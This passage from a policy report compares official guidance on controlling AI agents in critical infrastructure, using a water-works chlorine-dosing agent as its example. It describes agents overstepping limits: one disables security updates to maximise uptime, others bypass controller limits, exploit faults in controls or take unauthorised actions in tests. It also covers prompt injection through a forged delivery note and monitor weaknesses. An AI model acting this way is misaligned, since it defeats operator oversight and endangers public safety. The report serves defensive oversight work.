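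None of the official texts sets a required error rate for an agent. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Princeton researchers argued to NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability. If this means the share of proposals that are correct, an agent making 60 proposals an hour would make a wrong one about every 17 hours at 99.9 per cent and about five times a year at 99.999 per cent. The earlier example assumed one harmful dose in ten years. Not every wrong dose is harmful, but even an agent at the top of the range would need strong layers around it.

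### Access, identity and roles

The guidance texts agree most closely on least privilege. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant. If data must reach the business network, the guidance suggests one-way transfers and an audited holding area. An attacker who took over the AI would then have no permanent path to the machinery.

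Sending data only outward from the plant works well when the AI just advises, as in CISA's example of a maintenance model that can only read plant data. But an agent that sets a dose has to send something back, and the guidance gives much less detail on that return path. The water works could push its measurements out and accept only a structured dose proposal addressed to the gate.

CISA also wants logs to record the AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. This supports separation of duties, because an auditor can compare the agent's commands with the operators' only if each is logged under its own identity.

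The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, and credentials that expire when the job ends. The system should check permission at every request, because an approval granted at start-up may be out of date when the agent uses it. Agents should not change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

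The guidance groups agent risks into five classes. The last column of the table shows the principle each class most directly threatens.

| Risk class | Example in the guidance | Principle at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to approve payments | Least privilege |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and poor separation lets an attacker reach the billing agents | Least privilege and defence in depth |
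| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | Defence in depth, through limits outside the model |
| Structure | Connected agents accept one another's invented outputs, and the errors spread | Independence between layers |
| Accountability | A chain of agents approves a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Separation of duties |

The guidance suggests separating duties by defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries. At the water works, one agent would read the measurements, another would plan and a third would send the order. This division limits what each agent can reach, but none of the three roles is an approver or auditor, so adopting them alone would not separate control over the work. The guidance partly fills this gap by also recommending that agents have no write access to logs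 and that a person review any request to delete records.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote for laboratories but give much of the same advice. Their practices include strict lists of permitted network connections and infrastructure that staff use once and then discard. The three bodies are also the most pessimistic about AI agents. According to the National Law Review, operators building controls should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit faults in them. The practices therefore call for both people and AI to test the controls by attacking them. But organisations should use AI attackers only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At the works, this rules out using them on the live plant.

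### Who has to approve

CISA advises owners to limit how far AI actively controls systems without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes control logic, CISA suggests adding points at which a person steps in, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state. This is a weak form of multi-party authorisation, in which the only parties are the AI and one person. Its guidance sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle.

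Adelard considers keeping a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. In a highly autonomous system, people may be able to do little more than review logs and trends. The study suggests reducing the AI's autonomy if operators cannot keep adequate control. For the chlorine agent, that would mean having it make fewer proposals, or make them more slowly, rather than adding approvers.

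Of the four texts, only the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance sets levels of approval according to the stakes. Several agents should approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and a person should also approve it when they are high. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. This last rule matches the policy gate at the water works.

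The advice on moderate stakes is much weaker because it does not require the approving agents to be independent of each other. The guidance warns that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms", but relies on consensus without explaining how to protect it. The water works should let two agents approve a dose on this basis only if it has tested them together.

### Returning to operation without AI

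Following the principle of defence in depth, CISA asks owners to set thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's performance falls too low. Owners should also have failsafe mechanisms that return the process to ordinary automation or manual operation, and plans for bypassing or replacing the AI.

The guidance also recommends that contracts let the owner switch off AI features, and that owners ask before buying whether the equipment can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. The guidance gives no figures, so the owner has to choose the thresholds.

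Adelard is less optimistic about automatic fallback. If an ordinary program could do the AI's job, the plant would probably use that program, so any handover is likely to be to a person. The water works is better placed because its fixed-dose controller can take over for a while.

Retraining a model can introduce errors in places that seem unrelated to the change, so Adelard expects much more retesting than for conventional software. Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to justify models that continue to learn in service. An owner could run the fallback controller during each round of retesting, which would also give staff regular practice with it.

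The ten practices include shutdown policies for cases where an agent's monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Before restarting the agent, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. In a laboratory, the main loss from an automatic shutdown is computing time. At the water works, a shutdown would stop the dosing decisions, so the fallback controller has to take over before the agent shuts down.

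### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and they either define the agent's task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies' examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators. An event that almost becomes an incident is a near-miss. The National Law Review explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

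The definition fills a gap. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. However, the definition leaves out actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor planted in the model, because in those cases an attacker gave the instruction.

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* by its harm rather than its cause. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The table applies both definitions to the water works.

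| Event | US control incident? | EU serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A forged delivery note makes the agent cut the dose, and people become seriously ill | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| The dosing command times out, so the agent bypasses the controller's limits; nobody is harmed | Yes, if the action is significant | No |
| The agent misjudges muddy water and chooses too low a dose within its permitted range, and people become seriously ill | Probably not, because it broke no control | Yes |

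The works should record all three events, because an owner who tracked only control incidents would miss the two that made people ill, and one who tracked only serious incidents would miss the bypass, which is the best early warning.

Reporting duties also differ between the EU and the United States. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. In the United States, existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents still apply, but reporting a control incident as such is voluntary.

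Critics object that the ten practices leave out the outside parties that AI agents affect. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. A waterworks could be affected in the same way. The critics are right that the practices are not written for such parties, but they do ask developers to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised.

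The same executive objects that the practices list the model, its software, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but omit identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. BeyondTrust, another security company, sponsored an article that criticises the exclusion of prompt injection, as reported in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. During an incident, investigators know which credentials an agent used, what those credentials allowed and what the log recorded, but they rarely know why the agent acted. Both companies sell products in this area, but their point applies to the forged delivery note. The operators would see an unexplained cut in the dose long before they found the forgery, and they would have to stop the agent whether or not they had found it.

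Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries also need a common record of failures and near-misses. It cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products, but it does show that near-misses can be common enough to learn from.

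NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. The second part could include the misjudged dose, which the present definition does not cover. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many services. They wanted more work on revoking an agent's credentials and permissions instead.

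### No test for an independent checker

Several of the texts recommend using one AI to check another, but none explains how an owner should show that the checker is independent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests a second agent that compares new tasks with policy, redundant agents that validate one another's outputs, and "multiple independent monitoring systems". It gives no method for measuring whether the agents make the same mistakes, so an owner could install two copies of the same model and claim to have followed the advice.

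NIST, NSA and CISA advise that, after an incident, investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family than the model involved. This rules out using a copy of the same model as the checker, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The advice also applies to investigations, where people have time to look again, and not to a checker that must accept or refuse a dose within minutes.

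According to Adelard's study, some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI can monitor it, but that monitor can have the same weaknesses as the system it watches. A model's confidence score is at best an approximation, and engineers should not use it as a probability in reliability calculations. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs often depends on the same training data as the model. Adelard calls for more research on monitoring and does not propose a pass mark.

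Older safety rules are much clearer on this point. The process-industry standard limits how much risk reduction can be claimed for an ordinary control function, and NRC reviewers expect applicants to assume that identical software fails everywhere at once. There is no equivalent official test for an AI checker at the water works. Until there is, the owner could report the checker's measured miss rate in the safety case, with separate results for storms, sensor faults and other hard conditions, so that a regulator has a figure to challenge.
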